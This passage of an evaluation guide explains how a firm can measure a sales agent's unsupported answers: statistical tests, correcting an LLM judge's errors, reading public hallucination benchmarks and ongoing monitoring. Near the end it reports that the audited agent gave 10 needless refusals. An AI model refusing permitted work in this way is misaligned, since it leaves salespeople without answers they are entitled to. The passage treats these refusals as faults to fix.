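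Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, since an agent that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. Repeats are still useful for finding answers that vary from run to run.

If the firm tests two versions of the agent on separate samples, it needs about 1,500 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 7.5% to 5%. It can use far fewer by giving both versions the same questions and looking only at those where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose there are 28 of these, and the new version was right on 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.6% of the time.

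Published scores deserve caution too, because developers sometimes revise them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed several results for GPT-6 Astra after publishing them. The Next Web counts five changes.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Few firms can pay people to read 10,000 answers a month, so they often have a language model judge whether the record supports each one. The judge makes mistakes too, and these change the measured rate:

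measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

- p is the true share of unsupported answers.
- s is the share of unsupported answers that the judge flags.
- f is the share of supported answers that it flags by mistake.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 3% | 7.25% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

When unsupported answers are rare, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and the measured rate of unsupported answers is higher than the true rate. The measured rate is too low once more than 20% of answers are unsupported, because the judge then misses more of them than it flags by mistake. These errors also make improvements look smaller. If the firm cuts the true rate from 3% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only about a fifth, and managers may conclude that the repair hardly worked.

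To correct for this, people label a random sample of the answers the judge flagged and another of those it passed, without seeing its verdicts. Suppose the judge flagged 725 of 10,000 answers. People find 66 unsupported answers in a sample of 200 that were flagged (33%) and 3 in a sample of 400 that passed (0.75%).

| | Answers | Unsupported in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 725 | 33% | 239 |
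| Passed | 9,275 | 0.75% | 70 |
| All | 10,000 | | 309, or 3.1% |

A firm that reviewed only the flagged answers would miss about 70 unsupported ones. The passed answers are also the main source of uncertainty in the overall rate. Three errors in 400 are consistent with a rate between 0.2% and 2.2%, so the overall rate could be between 2.5% and 4.4%, even if the 33% were exact. Any extra labelling time should therefore go mostly to passed answers.

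The firm needs new labels after it changes the agent or the judge, because either change may affect how well the judge spots mistakes. The judge also needs the relevant entry from the system of record. OpenAI graded GPT-5.2 with a model that had web access, according to Aigazine. Web access lets a judge check public facts, but not what a customer's contract says.

### What public tests measure

Firms often use public leaderboards to choose a model, since these are much cheaper than an audit. Two well-known tests measure what a model can recall. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks questions in several professional fields, and SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of SimpleQA questions. Two others, Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding and a leaderboard run by the search and RAG software company Vectara, measure whether a model keeps to a text it has been given.

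| Test | What the model receives | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A question | Knowledge, and declining when it lacks the knowledge |
| SimpleQA Verified | A short question with one right answer | Knowledge, with some credit for declining |
| FACTS Grounding | A long document and a request | Whether the document supports the response, and whether the response meets the request |
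| Vectara's leaderboard | A document to summarise | How often the summary adds something the document doesn't support |

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model answered wrongly or declined. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of 89%. Of every 100 questions, it answered about 50 correctly and 44 or 45 wrongly, and declined the rest, so about 47% of its answers were wrong. By the same formula, the Halden agent has a hallucination rate of 50%, because it gave 35 wrong answers and declined 35 times, but only 7.5% of its answers were wrong.

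SimpleQA Verified uses an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share of its attempted answers that were right. It gives only modest credit for declining to answer. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* looks at a model that got 15 of 50 SimpleQA questions right and gave 18 wrong answers with full confidence. If it had declined those 18 questions, the share of attempted answers that were right would have risen from 34% to 58%, but its F1 score only from 0.32 to about 0.40. For a sales team, avoiding 18 confident errors would matter much more than that small gain in F1 suggests.

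Rates on Vectara's leaderboard are far lower because the model is given a text that contains the answer. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 1.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.6% and Grok 4 4.8%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. All three models are now old, and The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* notes that such figures apply only to summaries of a supplied text. This test and the one on which GPT-5.4 scored 89% measure almost unrelated things, so the gap between that score and GPT-5's 1.4% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

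None of the four tests predicts how an agent will do on a private record. The recall tests measure memory, which the Halden agent isn't supposed to use for prices. The other two supply the document, so they wouldn't catch the agent opening the entry for Halden Software by mistake. A faithful summary of an outdated price list would also pass. A firm can reasonably use these tests to pick two or three models, then run its own questions on each. For questions like the one about the certificate, the most useful public result is probably how often a model declines to answer on AA-Omniscience.

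Developers' own tests have similar limits, and the measured improvement depends on the questions. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations where users had flagged a factual error.

Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports a larger improvement for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. Blake states that the model cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's own benchmarks at low reasoning effort, but doesn't name the model that scored 53.6%. It may be GPT-5.6 Terra, the main point of comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. However, Schenck (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, compares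 the new model's error rate with that of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. OpenAI's announcement describes "a significant step up on factuality", but the two percentages are second-hand and unconfirmed, so they are a poor basis for a firm's decisions.

Blake also calls 16.7% "the floor, not the ceiling" for errors in real use, but that doesn't follow. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged, and a test made of known failures gives a much higher error rate than ordinary questions do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the same point about a deliberately difficult set of prompts for disallowed content. If the 16.7% comes from tests like these, Terra's error rate in everyday use could be far lower.

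### Monitoring and retesting

An audit describes the agent only as it was when the firm tested it. To notice later changes, the firm needs a log of each run that contains:

- the request and the final answer or action
- the versions of the model and its instructions
- every tool call and its result
- the identifier and version of each entry that the agent used
- the claim checker's verdicts, and any correction by the salesperson.

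Logs can become expensive. In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure it covered. A firm that needs to save money could keep full logs only for runs that changed data or sent a message, and for a random sample of the rest.

Complaints are a poor measure of errors, because a salesperson who believes the $55 price won't report it. Having someone check 50 random answers every month is better. At an error rate of 7.5%, about four of them will be wrong. Nine or more errors would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to investigate. Smaller changes won't show up in a single month.

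The firm should rerun the full test after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the structure of the record, and after a large data import. Software should generate the expected answers from the current record each time, because a test with a fixed answer key would count Halden's new price as an error. The provider of a rented model can also change it without changing its name. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its scores for earlier models come from recent versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Where the provider allows it, the firm should choose a specific version and test the next one before switching.

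Past requests are useful for such a test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model generate a new last reply, and counted how often these replies broke OpenAI's content rules. It also had GPT-5.5 regenerate its own replies and compared the two sets, so that any flaw in the method would affect both. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

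That exercise measured disallowed content, but the Halden firm can use the same approach to measure invented facts. It would run the old and new models on last month's requests and give them the tool results saved in the log. The log has no result for a call that only the new model makes, so the software has to run that call on a test copy of the record.

Somebody also has to act on the results. In Splunk's survey, 38% said their organisation hadn't decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. In the Halden audit, the owners of the fields are responsible for fixing the 20 data errors, and the agent's builders are responsible for fixing the 15 unsupported answers and 10 needless refusals. If the firm sends all of them to the builders, the builders may spend months replacing models and rewriting instructions while the 20 wrong entries stay in the record.
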